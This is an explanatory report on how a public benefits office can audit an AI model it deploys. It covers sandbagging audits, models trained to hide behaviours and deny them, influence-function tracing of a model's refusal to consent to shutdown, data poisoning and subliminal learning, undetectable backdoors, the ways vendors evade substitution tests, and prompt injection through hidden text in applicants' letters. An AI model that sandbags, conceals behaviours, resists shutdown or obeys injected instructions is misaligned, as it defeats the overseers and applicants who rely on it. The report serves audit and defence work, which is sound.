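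*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also reports false alarms. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had access to the activations and 160 working hours to tell them apart. It missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

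Probes gave better evidence of underperformance than questioning did, but the odd habits caused false alarms. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been concealing an ability.

Human investigators cannot play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit to it. The investigator examined every version 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

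| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

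The helper is another language model that writes a wide variety of prompts. Without it, the three best methods did no better than ordinary chat. The tools that read or change activations helped with the models easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the more effective training against confession, they did almost four percentage points worse than chat. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

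Reading activations did make a large difference in some cases. One group of models criticised proposed AI laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator confirmed the lead by asking the model questions. However, when the investigator could choose the first words of the model's reply, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts without reading activations.

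Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best methods as black-box tools, but many API customers could not use them. To make a model continue raw text or write the user's messages, an investigator has to control the exact format of the model's input, and an interface that accepts only chat messages does not allow this. Anyone with the weights has that control. A deployer may therefore gain more from the weights by testing the model freely than by reading its activations.

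It is unclear how far this applies to the office. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget for each attempt, so a skilled person might get more out of a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training, which is probably how the office's problem with irregular earnings arose. But the office already knows roughly what to look for, so its expert could search for features that respond to payslip gaps, weaken them, and check whether the scores of similar applicants fall.

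### Which training examples caused the behaviour?

Even a complete account of the mechanism would not explain why training produced it. For that, an investigator needs training-data attribution, and the best-known method is the influence function. It comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if the training data contained one more copy of an example, or one fewer. In the version that Grosse and colleagues give, the influence of a training example z on some measurable result f is

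I(z) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

- **θ\*** is the full set of trained weights.
- **f** is the number to explain, such as the applicant's refusal score. **∇f(θ\*)** lists how much that number would change if each weight rose slightly. The raised T means that this list is multiplied, entry by entry, with the list that the rest of the formula produces, and the products are added up.
- **L(z, θ\*)** is the model's error on the training example z, and **∇L(z, θ\*)** lists how that error would change with each weight. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, hence the minus sign.
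- **H**, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the slope of the average error over the whole training set changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, allows for the rest of the data. An example has more influence when it pushes the weights in a direction that the other examples hardly resist.

With N training examples, the predicted effect of adding a second copy of z is I(z)/N, and of removing z is −I(z)/N. Some papers leave out the minus sign because they define influence by removal.

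A toy model shows how the formula works. It has one weight, which is also the refusal score it gives to everyone. Its four training examples are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and training chooses the weight with the smallest average squared error, which is their mean, 0.5. To predict the effect of removing the example 0.8, we use ∇f = 1, H = 2 and ∇L = 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6. The influence is −1 × ½ × (−0.6) = 0.3, so removing the example should change the score by −0.3/4 = −0.075. Retraining without it lowers the score to 0.4, a change of −0.1. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and in this model it gets more accurate as the number of examples grows.

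A deployer who has only the weights cannot calculate every term in the formula. The weights are enough to calculate ∇f, but ∇L also requires the training example, and H requires the entire training set or a representative sample of it. The office's expert could pick a suspicious web page, use public text in place of the real training data, and calculate a score, but would not know whether the developer had ever used that page in training.

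Developers have the weights and the data, but they still have to approximate H, which would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has found a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop before that point, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their scores as estimates of a smaller adjustment that keeps the model close to its present state, rather than as predictions of what full retraining would do.

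The researchers looked for the sources of a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion, they included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story about a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that the larger model was imitating characters who want to survive. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so the office is unlikely to find one document behind its problem. The researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and their analysis did not cover fine-tuning.

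Later tests give reason for caution. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tested. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, in which they knew where the model's knowledge had come from. They trained one small model on a full set of text and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions would find the removed sentences.

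For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned only one. Results were better for some grammatical constructions, which appeared in up to 86% of the top examples. Because the highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, the method is useful for finding examples to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for telling a tribunal that a particular document caused a refusal.

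*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark on which no attribution method was best at every task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that each side in a dispute could look for the method that favours it. An office and a vendor that want to use attribution evidence should agree on the method before either sees the result.

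Retraining without the suspected examples would be a stronger test, but it takes a lot of computing even in research on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that it took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips. Another option is to keep a fuller record of the original training. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a prediction exactly into contributions from each training example, weight and training step. For three small models, the reconstructed predictions all matched the originals. However, the method needs the weights from every step, which are not feasible to store for a large model, so the researchers suggest using a sample of the steps.

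### Searching the data for the model's own words

A simpler approach is to look for the output in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches this data for exact matches to a model's output while the user waits. One of these models learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

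OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match. It estimates how unusual each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps those with the lowest products. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average. It is this fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary.

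When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the web page containing them. But Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a match as a cause. The model might have produced the sentence without that page, for instance because many other pages contain the same fact in different words. An exact search would have missed the passages that most influenced Grosse and colleagues' larger model, because they had few words in common with the model's reply. OLMoTrace also has trouble with lightly edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when someone had renamed the variables in a longer piece of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the code's source first.

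For the benefits office, the output "probably ineligible" is too short to trace, but a longer explanation from the model might be worth searching. If it referred to a rule that people must have a single employer, OLMoTrace might find a web page about another country's benefits, or about a rule that no longer applies. The office could then state the correct rule in the instructions and run the case again. This would test whether the instruction fixes the answer, but it would not prove where the error came from.

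### Poisoned data and inherited traits

Influence functions and text searches both start from an output that someone has noticed, but some training data has effects that nobody notices until a particular input appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make every model they studied, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain phrase. 100 documents were not enough. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

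The office's tests would probably miss a fault like this, because ordinary applications would not contain the phrase. Inspecting the data might reveal it, but in a collection as large as OLMo's, the 250 documents would be about one in 13 million, and very hard to find unless the inspector already knew the phrase. The experiment was limited to a simple effect, gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers do after pretraining. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

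A reader would at least recognise those 250 documents as strange. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case in which the data look harmless. They instructed one model to love a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers alone. The second model often came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in such cases, neither people nor an AI judge can find more than a trace of the trait in the data. This matters because developers increasingly train models on text from other models.

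Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when it had the same instructions as during fine-tuning, compared with 12.9% when it had none and 8.9% before fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA.

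A later paper, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), contradicts this. It reports that the effect doesn't require LoRA, or a teacher and student that share initial weights, pretraining data, size or design. Its models had only been pretrained, and in some experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the words alone. The two papers therefore tested different situations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently when both models come from the same original. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on that model's own outputs, or on those of a close relative, has the most reason to check for it.

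Reading the numbers would not help such a vendor, because standard checks of the data would miss the signal, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They did find a detectable pattern in one version of the experiment by calculating how the data would push the model's weights, which requires both the data and a model. It would also help to know which model generated the data and what instructions it had at the time, which a developer could leave out even when publishing the full dataset. If those instructions told the model to love owls, an investigator would know what to test for in the student.

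### Flaws that nobody can feasibly detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask what a dishonest developer could hide from a very capable investigator. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn a refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The model is as accurate as the bank expects on ordinary applications.

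One of their theorems applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. It shows that an investigator with black-box access cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

Another theorem shows that, if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, no efficient test can distinguish a tampered model from an honestly trained one, even when the investigator has all the weights and training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The training data are genuine, so publishing them would not expose the flaw.

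These results show what is possible in principle. Nobody has proved the stronger theorem for large language models, and neither theorem concerns accidental faults like the office's, which nobody has tried to conceal. But they do mean that a clean inspection can't prove that a model from an untrusted developer is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues consider having the developer prove that it carried out the training as agreed. The proof would have to cover everything that went into training, not just the data, and producing it would take considerably more work than the training itself. It would also be harder to arrange when the customer lets the developer decide how to train the model, as nearly every buyer of a pretrained model does.

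Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that defenders have better prospects against one common type of attack. If an attacker plants a flaw only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with the weights can in principle work out the rule that triggers it. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the flaw. In practice, these might come from an investigation after an incident. The result therefore helps a deployer that has already seen the flaw triggered, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the flaw beforehand.

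### Would publishing the data settle the matter?

Full disclosure of the training data would help the office less than it might expect. OLMoTrace shows that an institution can make trillions of tokens searchable, but someone has to build and maintain the index. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage. Publication also carries risks. They note that their tool could make private information, copyrighted text and toxic material easier to find. A developer could avoid some of these problems by running searches for outsiders without releasing the data, but the outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete.

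The search would also need a question with a clear answer, such as whether the model learned from a particular page or how often a phrase appears. The applicant wants to know why the model counts irregular earnings against people, which is harder to answer because the cause could be spread across thousands of ordinary texts that describe steady jobs as normal and gaps between them as suspicious. An investigator could count such texts to show that this explanation is plausible, but to show that it is correct, someone would have to change the data and train the model again.

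The cost makes this unrealistic for a leading model's pretraining data. It is more realistic for post-training data, which for the OLMo model described above come to 1.7 million documents and less than 0.04% of all the tokens. Post-training data are also a likely source of a fault in how a model judges applications, especially if the vendor fine-tuned it on past benefit decisions, so the office should ask about those examples first. If many of them show caseworkers refusing people with two jobs, the vendor can correct or remove them, repeat only the fine-tuning, and run the applicant's file through both versions. A lower refusal score in repeated runs of the corrected version would be better evidence of the cause than an influence score or a matching phrase.

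## How can a deployer check which model it is running?

The office can compare a corrected model with the original only if it knows which of them produced each score. Its other tests depend on this too. If the office measured its product's 94% accuracy in March and the vendor changed the model in May, that figure describes a system the office no longer uses. An explanation of an April refusal may also fail a tribunal's check in June, because the altered applications used in the check now go to a different model.

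*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) separates two claims that test reports usually combine: that a system got a certain result when tested, and that people who later use the same name reach the same system. The office's 94% can be accurate for March and still be poor evidence about June, when the same name may reach a different system.

### What can change behind a model's name

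Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over those three months, so a customer could not have guessed whether a model had become better or worse. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model kept the same name throughout, and users could not tell which version they had.

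A vendor can also change the service without training anything. It might compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization), which saves memory and leaves most abilities intact. It might send some requests to another model, or keep the advertised model but rewrite the hidden instructions and filters around it.

In June 2026, a dispute arose over a hidden filter described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which covertly made the model less effective for people developing leading AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company dropped the secrecy after researchers accused it of sabotage. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". A customer who got worse answers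 would have had no sign that a filter was responsible, although the policy never targeted benefit applications.

Rerouting is now more visible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that API customers can choose to have a second model answer requests that a safety filter declines, and that the response names the model that answered. In its own apps, Anthropic switches models by default and labels the answer. The filter also reads uploaded files, so something in an applicant's letter could trigger the switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described rerouting some requests in its coding tool, Codex, to GPT-5.2. At the time, only a test version of one program told users about it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that flagged API requests return an error instead.

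### Fixed versions and retirement dates

The simplest protection is version pinning, or requesting one fixed version instead of whatever the vendor currently recommends. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic never updates the weights behind an existing model ID. For some older models it also accepts a shorter name that points to the latest version, so a deployer should check which kind of name its product uses. Even when the ID is fixed, Anthropic can change the safety filters, the software that routes requests and the way the model picks each word, and it warns that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

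Ristea and Mavroudis examined how stable OpenAI's fixed versions were. Some OpenAI responses included a code identifying the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes by repeatedly sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. The most consistent was a dated version of GPT-4o, which still returned 37 different codes, the most common of which appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code means, and different hardware might be enough to alter it, so these results don't show that the weights changed. But a customer can't use the code to prove that two answers came from the same setup, and OpenAI's newer interface doesn't supply it.

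Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. On 23 November 2026, it gave exactly 60 days' notice that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. Cloud platforms that sell the same models may set different retirement dates.

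Sixty days is a short time for an office to test the replacement on old applications, group by group, and an appeal can easily take longer. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, and OpenAI sometimes sells continued access. Neither arrangement guarantees that a small customer can rerun one disputed case. The office should ask the software firm for a pinned version, notice of every change to the instructions and filters, and a way to rerun cases until the time for appeals has passed. Armed forces that buy commercial models have similar concerns about vendor updates.

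Fine-tuned models are even harder to keep, because OpenAI shuts them down along with the model they came from. From 6 January 2027, existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning platform will also be unable to start new training jobs. A software firm that had fine-tuned a model there on past benefit decisions could then no longer correct the examples and repeat the training.

### Comparing the answers

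If the office suspects a switch, it might ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually identify their family and developer, but not their size or whether someone had compressed them. Even the answers about family and developer were often wrong when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be Meta's Llama.

Comparing many answers from the served model with answers from a trusted copy works better. A common measure of the difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

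MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the trusted reference and Q is the served model. The answers x and x′ come independently from P, y and y′ come independently from Q, and E is the average over many pairs of answers. The kernel, k, scores how similar two answers are. The formula compares how similar each model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to the other model's answers.

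Suppose the reference model and the served model each answer yes or no to "Is this application complete?", and the kernel scores 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers yes 90% of the time, and the served model 70%.

- Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two answers from the served model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
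- One answer from each match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2(0.66) = 0.08. If both models had said yes equally often, it would have been zero.

The office sees only samples, and two samples from the same model can differ by chance. To check whether chance could explain the difference, it can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real samples did. With ten answers from each model, nine yeses from one and seven from the other would be no evidence of a difference, because 58% of random splits produce a gap at least that large. With 100 answers from each, 90 yeses against 70 would be strong evidence, because fewer than one random split in 500 produces a gap that large.

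This kernel is of little use for long answers, which are rarely identical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten answers per snippet. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked versions was 77.4%.

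They then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024. A service failed only if its answers differed both from those of Meta's full-precision weights and from those of a common, slightly less precise version. Eleven failed, and some gave answers further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. The test does not show why a service failed, which might be because of compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, though Gao and colleagues say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing.

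A vendor has several ways to avoid detection. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the same test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it rarely detected even complete replacement. Trained text classifiers could not tell compressed models from the originals either. Compression lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a general-knowledge test only from 78.17% to 77.84%. The office might not mind such a small loss of accuracy, unless it fell mostly on applicants with irregular earnings.

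These tests will also flag honest vendors if they treat every difference in output as a substitution. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services with random variation turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A more tolerant test would reduce these false alarms but may miss real substitutions.

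*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the service:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t was under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ, and σₜ² is its variance. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers' scores together. The method removes most of this shift by adjusting one number, the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, since these may have come from another model.

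API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. When a vendor took 10% of its answers from a substitute model, API-TAIL detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 US cents. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the main comparisons. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL also detected nothing, even with 400 requests.

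API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it to check a service advertised as running GPT or Claude. An outsider can instead compare the service with the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On questions from medical exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. A reseller with a city contract and a documented source is a safer choice, but the office can still ask for the same comparison. The office may not need long answers for this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, because models differ in which answers they tend to give when asked to choose at random. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools an AI agent chooses to use.

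The product's own past behaviour is probably the most useful reference for the office. On the day the office finishes its tests, it can save many answers to a fixed set of applications, especially ones close to the line between two piles, and then repeat the set every week. This might reveal a change in the weights, instructions or filters, although it would not show which of them had changed. At a false alarm rate of 5%, weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year, so the office may prefer a rate of 1%. It should also mix the test cases with ordinary work, because a vendor that recognises them could send only those to the original model. The office cannot control some settings. For example, Anthropic removed temperature from the latest version of its API in October 2026.

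### Hashes, secure hardware and mathematical proofs

An office that downloads a model can check it much more easily, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one the developer published, the office has the same file. The check is free and quick. The office should then run its own saved copy, since a public site may later put a different file under the same name. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models has an entry for this kind of evidence of authenticity.

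A matching hash verifies only the file. It does not prove that the office's software loads that file, or that the instructions and settings are the ones the office tested. A hash does not help with an API either, because the customer never receives the file and has to trust the vendor about which model is running.

Secure hardware can fill part of that gap. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. When the service starts, the hardware records hashes of the weights and software and issues a signed report, a process called attestation. The service then signs each answer with a key tied to that report. A customer who knows the expected hashes can check which model and configuration produced an answer without seeing the weights. If the vendor changes anything the report covers, the report changes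 too.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected service produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With one request at a time, it produced 15% less text per second and took 9% longer to begin. These slowdowns look acceptable for sorting applications. Ristea and Mavroudis consider the setup a bigger obstacle, because commercial AI services lack the necessary key-management system and the vendor has to cooperate. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the method fails if the vendor controls the whole attestation system.

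A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove, for each answer, that those weights produced the answer from the given input. It could also prove that the same model reached a certain score on an agreed test. Such a proof would be useful to an office whose vendor calls its weights a trade secret, provided the test resembled the office's own applications.

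The main difficulty is the amount of computation a proof requires. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Researchers have since designed proofs for large language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial in 2025. Generating a proof for every sorted application would therefore be hard to justify, but doing so only for disputed ones would be more realistic, if the vendor had kept the exact inputs and weights.

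These methods establish only which model ran, not what data it was trained on, whether its developer was honest about that data, or whether its outputs are fair to people. For example, a model trained on poisoned documents would still have a valid hash.

### What to record for each decision

Most offices won't get signed reports from their vendors soon, so they depend mostly on their own records. For each application, the office should save the following at the time of the decision.

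| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model version | The model the office requested, the one that answered, and the version of any filters. For a downloaded model, also the hash |
| Full input | Everything the model received, including the standing instructions and any text that software extracted from scanned documents |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of the rules or other pages that the system looked up, as they stood that day |
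| Settings | Temperature where the customer can set it, length limits, available tools and the software version |
| Output | The complete answer, any score, and any reasoning or summary that the vendor supplied |
| Human action | Who decided and when, which evidence they opened, whether they followed the suggestion, and why |

The model that answered can differ from the one the office requested. After one of Anthropic's models declines a request and another takes over, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. Those later answers contain no block marking a switch, so the software has to check the field that names the model in every response. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a testing tool that already records which model gave each answer. The software should save refusals too. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response, often with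 no text, so a carelessly written product might mark the application as incomplete.

With a finished product, the software firm holds much of this information, so the contract has to require the firm to save and share it. If the firm doesn't want to reveal its instructions, it could give the office a hash of them and keep the text for a tribunal, which could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the text.

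The office can use a complete record to show what the model received and returned and what the caseworker did next. Some errors will be obvious without access to the model. For example, the system may have retrieved last year's rules, or the scanning software may have turned "April: 1,150" into "April: 1". If the same version is still running, the office can also submit the case again, preferably many times, since a single different answer could be due to chance.

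The record cannot show what happened inside the model, and the office has only the vendor's word for which model it ran unless a signed report or a proof confirms it. Once the model is retired, nobody can use the record to find out how it would have treated a slightly different application, such as the applicant's file without the payslip gap. The office should therefore run a few altered copies of each refused application while the model is still available, and save the results with the file.

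## Do vendors' documents tell deployers what they need?

The office's own records begin on the day it starts using the product. For earlier information, such as the model's training data or the weaknesses found in testing, the office depends on what the developer and the software firm have written down. Several standard documents serve this purpose, and each covers a different part of the chain from training data to finished product.

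### Five kinds of document

- **A datasheet for a dataset** explains why someone collected the data, whom and what it covers, how they obtained, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of specifications. A datasheet for the software firm's fine-tuning data could tell the office that the examples were one city's past decisions, and how many of them involved irregular earnings.
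- **A model card** is a short document on a model's intended uses, data, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, wanted developers to break the results down by group.
- **A system card** covers a model together with the safeguards around it. Several leading developers publish one when they release a major model, and it is usually much longer than a model card.
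- **A supplier fact sheet** is the vendor's account of the product that the customer will actually receive. Researchers at IBM proposed it in 2019, modelled on the declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard.
- **An AI bill of materials** lists a product's components, including models, datasets and software libraries, with the supplier, version and licence of each. It contains no test results, but the office could use it to find out which model it is running and then look up that model's system card.

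### What the office can learn from a system card

Suppose the bill of materials names Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model begins by summarising the company's pre-release tests, which cover weapons, hacking, AI research, harmful requests, bias, and the model's behaviour as an agent. The office could use the results as follows.

| What the office wants to know | What it can learn from the card |
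|---|---|
| Could instructions hidden in an applicant's letter change the result? | Something. In every reported test of such attacks, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better |
| Does the model treat some groups worse than others? | A little. Results on a set of tests that included bias were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5 |
| Did the developer know of any weaknesses? | Yes, where Anthropic tested for them and reported the result |
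| Did anyone outside the company test the model? | Yes, but on AI research |
| How often will the product sort applications wrongly? | Nothing directly, because the answer also depends on the benefit rules and the software firm's instructions |
| Why did this applicant end up in the third pile? | Nothing, because a general document cannot explain a single later output |

The first row matters because an applicant, or someone paid to fill in forms, could add white text to a letter telling the model to rate the application as eligible. The office can at least learn that Anthropic tested for this kind of attack, called prompt injection. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions, so the software firm should run its own tests with doctored letters.

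The result on bias is harder to use, because "comparable to Opus 5" helps only deployers who know how Opus 5 did, and there is no common scale. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of leading models rarely report results on shared tests of responsible behaviour, and nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness.

METR (2026) ran the outside test unpaid, with API access for ten business days. It used five tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The test provides useful evidence about speeding up AI research, which a benefits office has no reason to ask about.

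The version that a developer tests may also differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards that it applies in production. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the related model Claude Fable 5, explains that tests run without Anthropic's filters measure a model that the public cannot use, but scores obtained with the filters may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters.

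A system card may describe training data in only a sentence or two. Anthropic describes Fable 5's data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Compulsory disclosure is not always much more specific. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and describes the text in general terms.

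The office should also save a dated copy of any card it relies on. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it, fixing an error in the description of one result and changing the model's name on several figures from "Mythos" to "Fable". The two models share the same weights but have different safeguards, so a customer could have attributed the results in those figures to the wrong product.

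### How much do developers disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate public disclosure. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

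The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies earned on average 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% for computing power. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned nothing for basic information about the model. All 13 published a change log, but six did not explain how they number and retire versions, which a deployer needs to know if it wants to keep the version it tested.

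A vendor can earn a full point while disclosing very little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic earned its point for disclosing how it acquires data by listing its sources in the Claude 4 card. These were public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had consented, and data Anthropic generated itself. The benefits office could not tell from this list whether the model had read anything about benefits. Downloadable models are often no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

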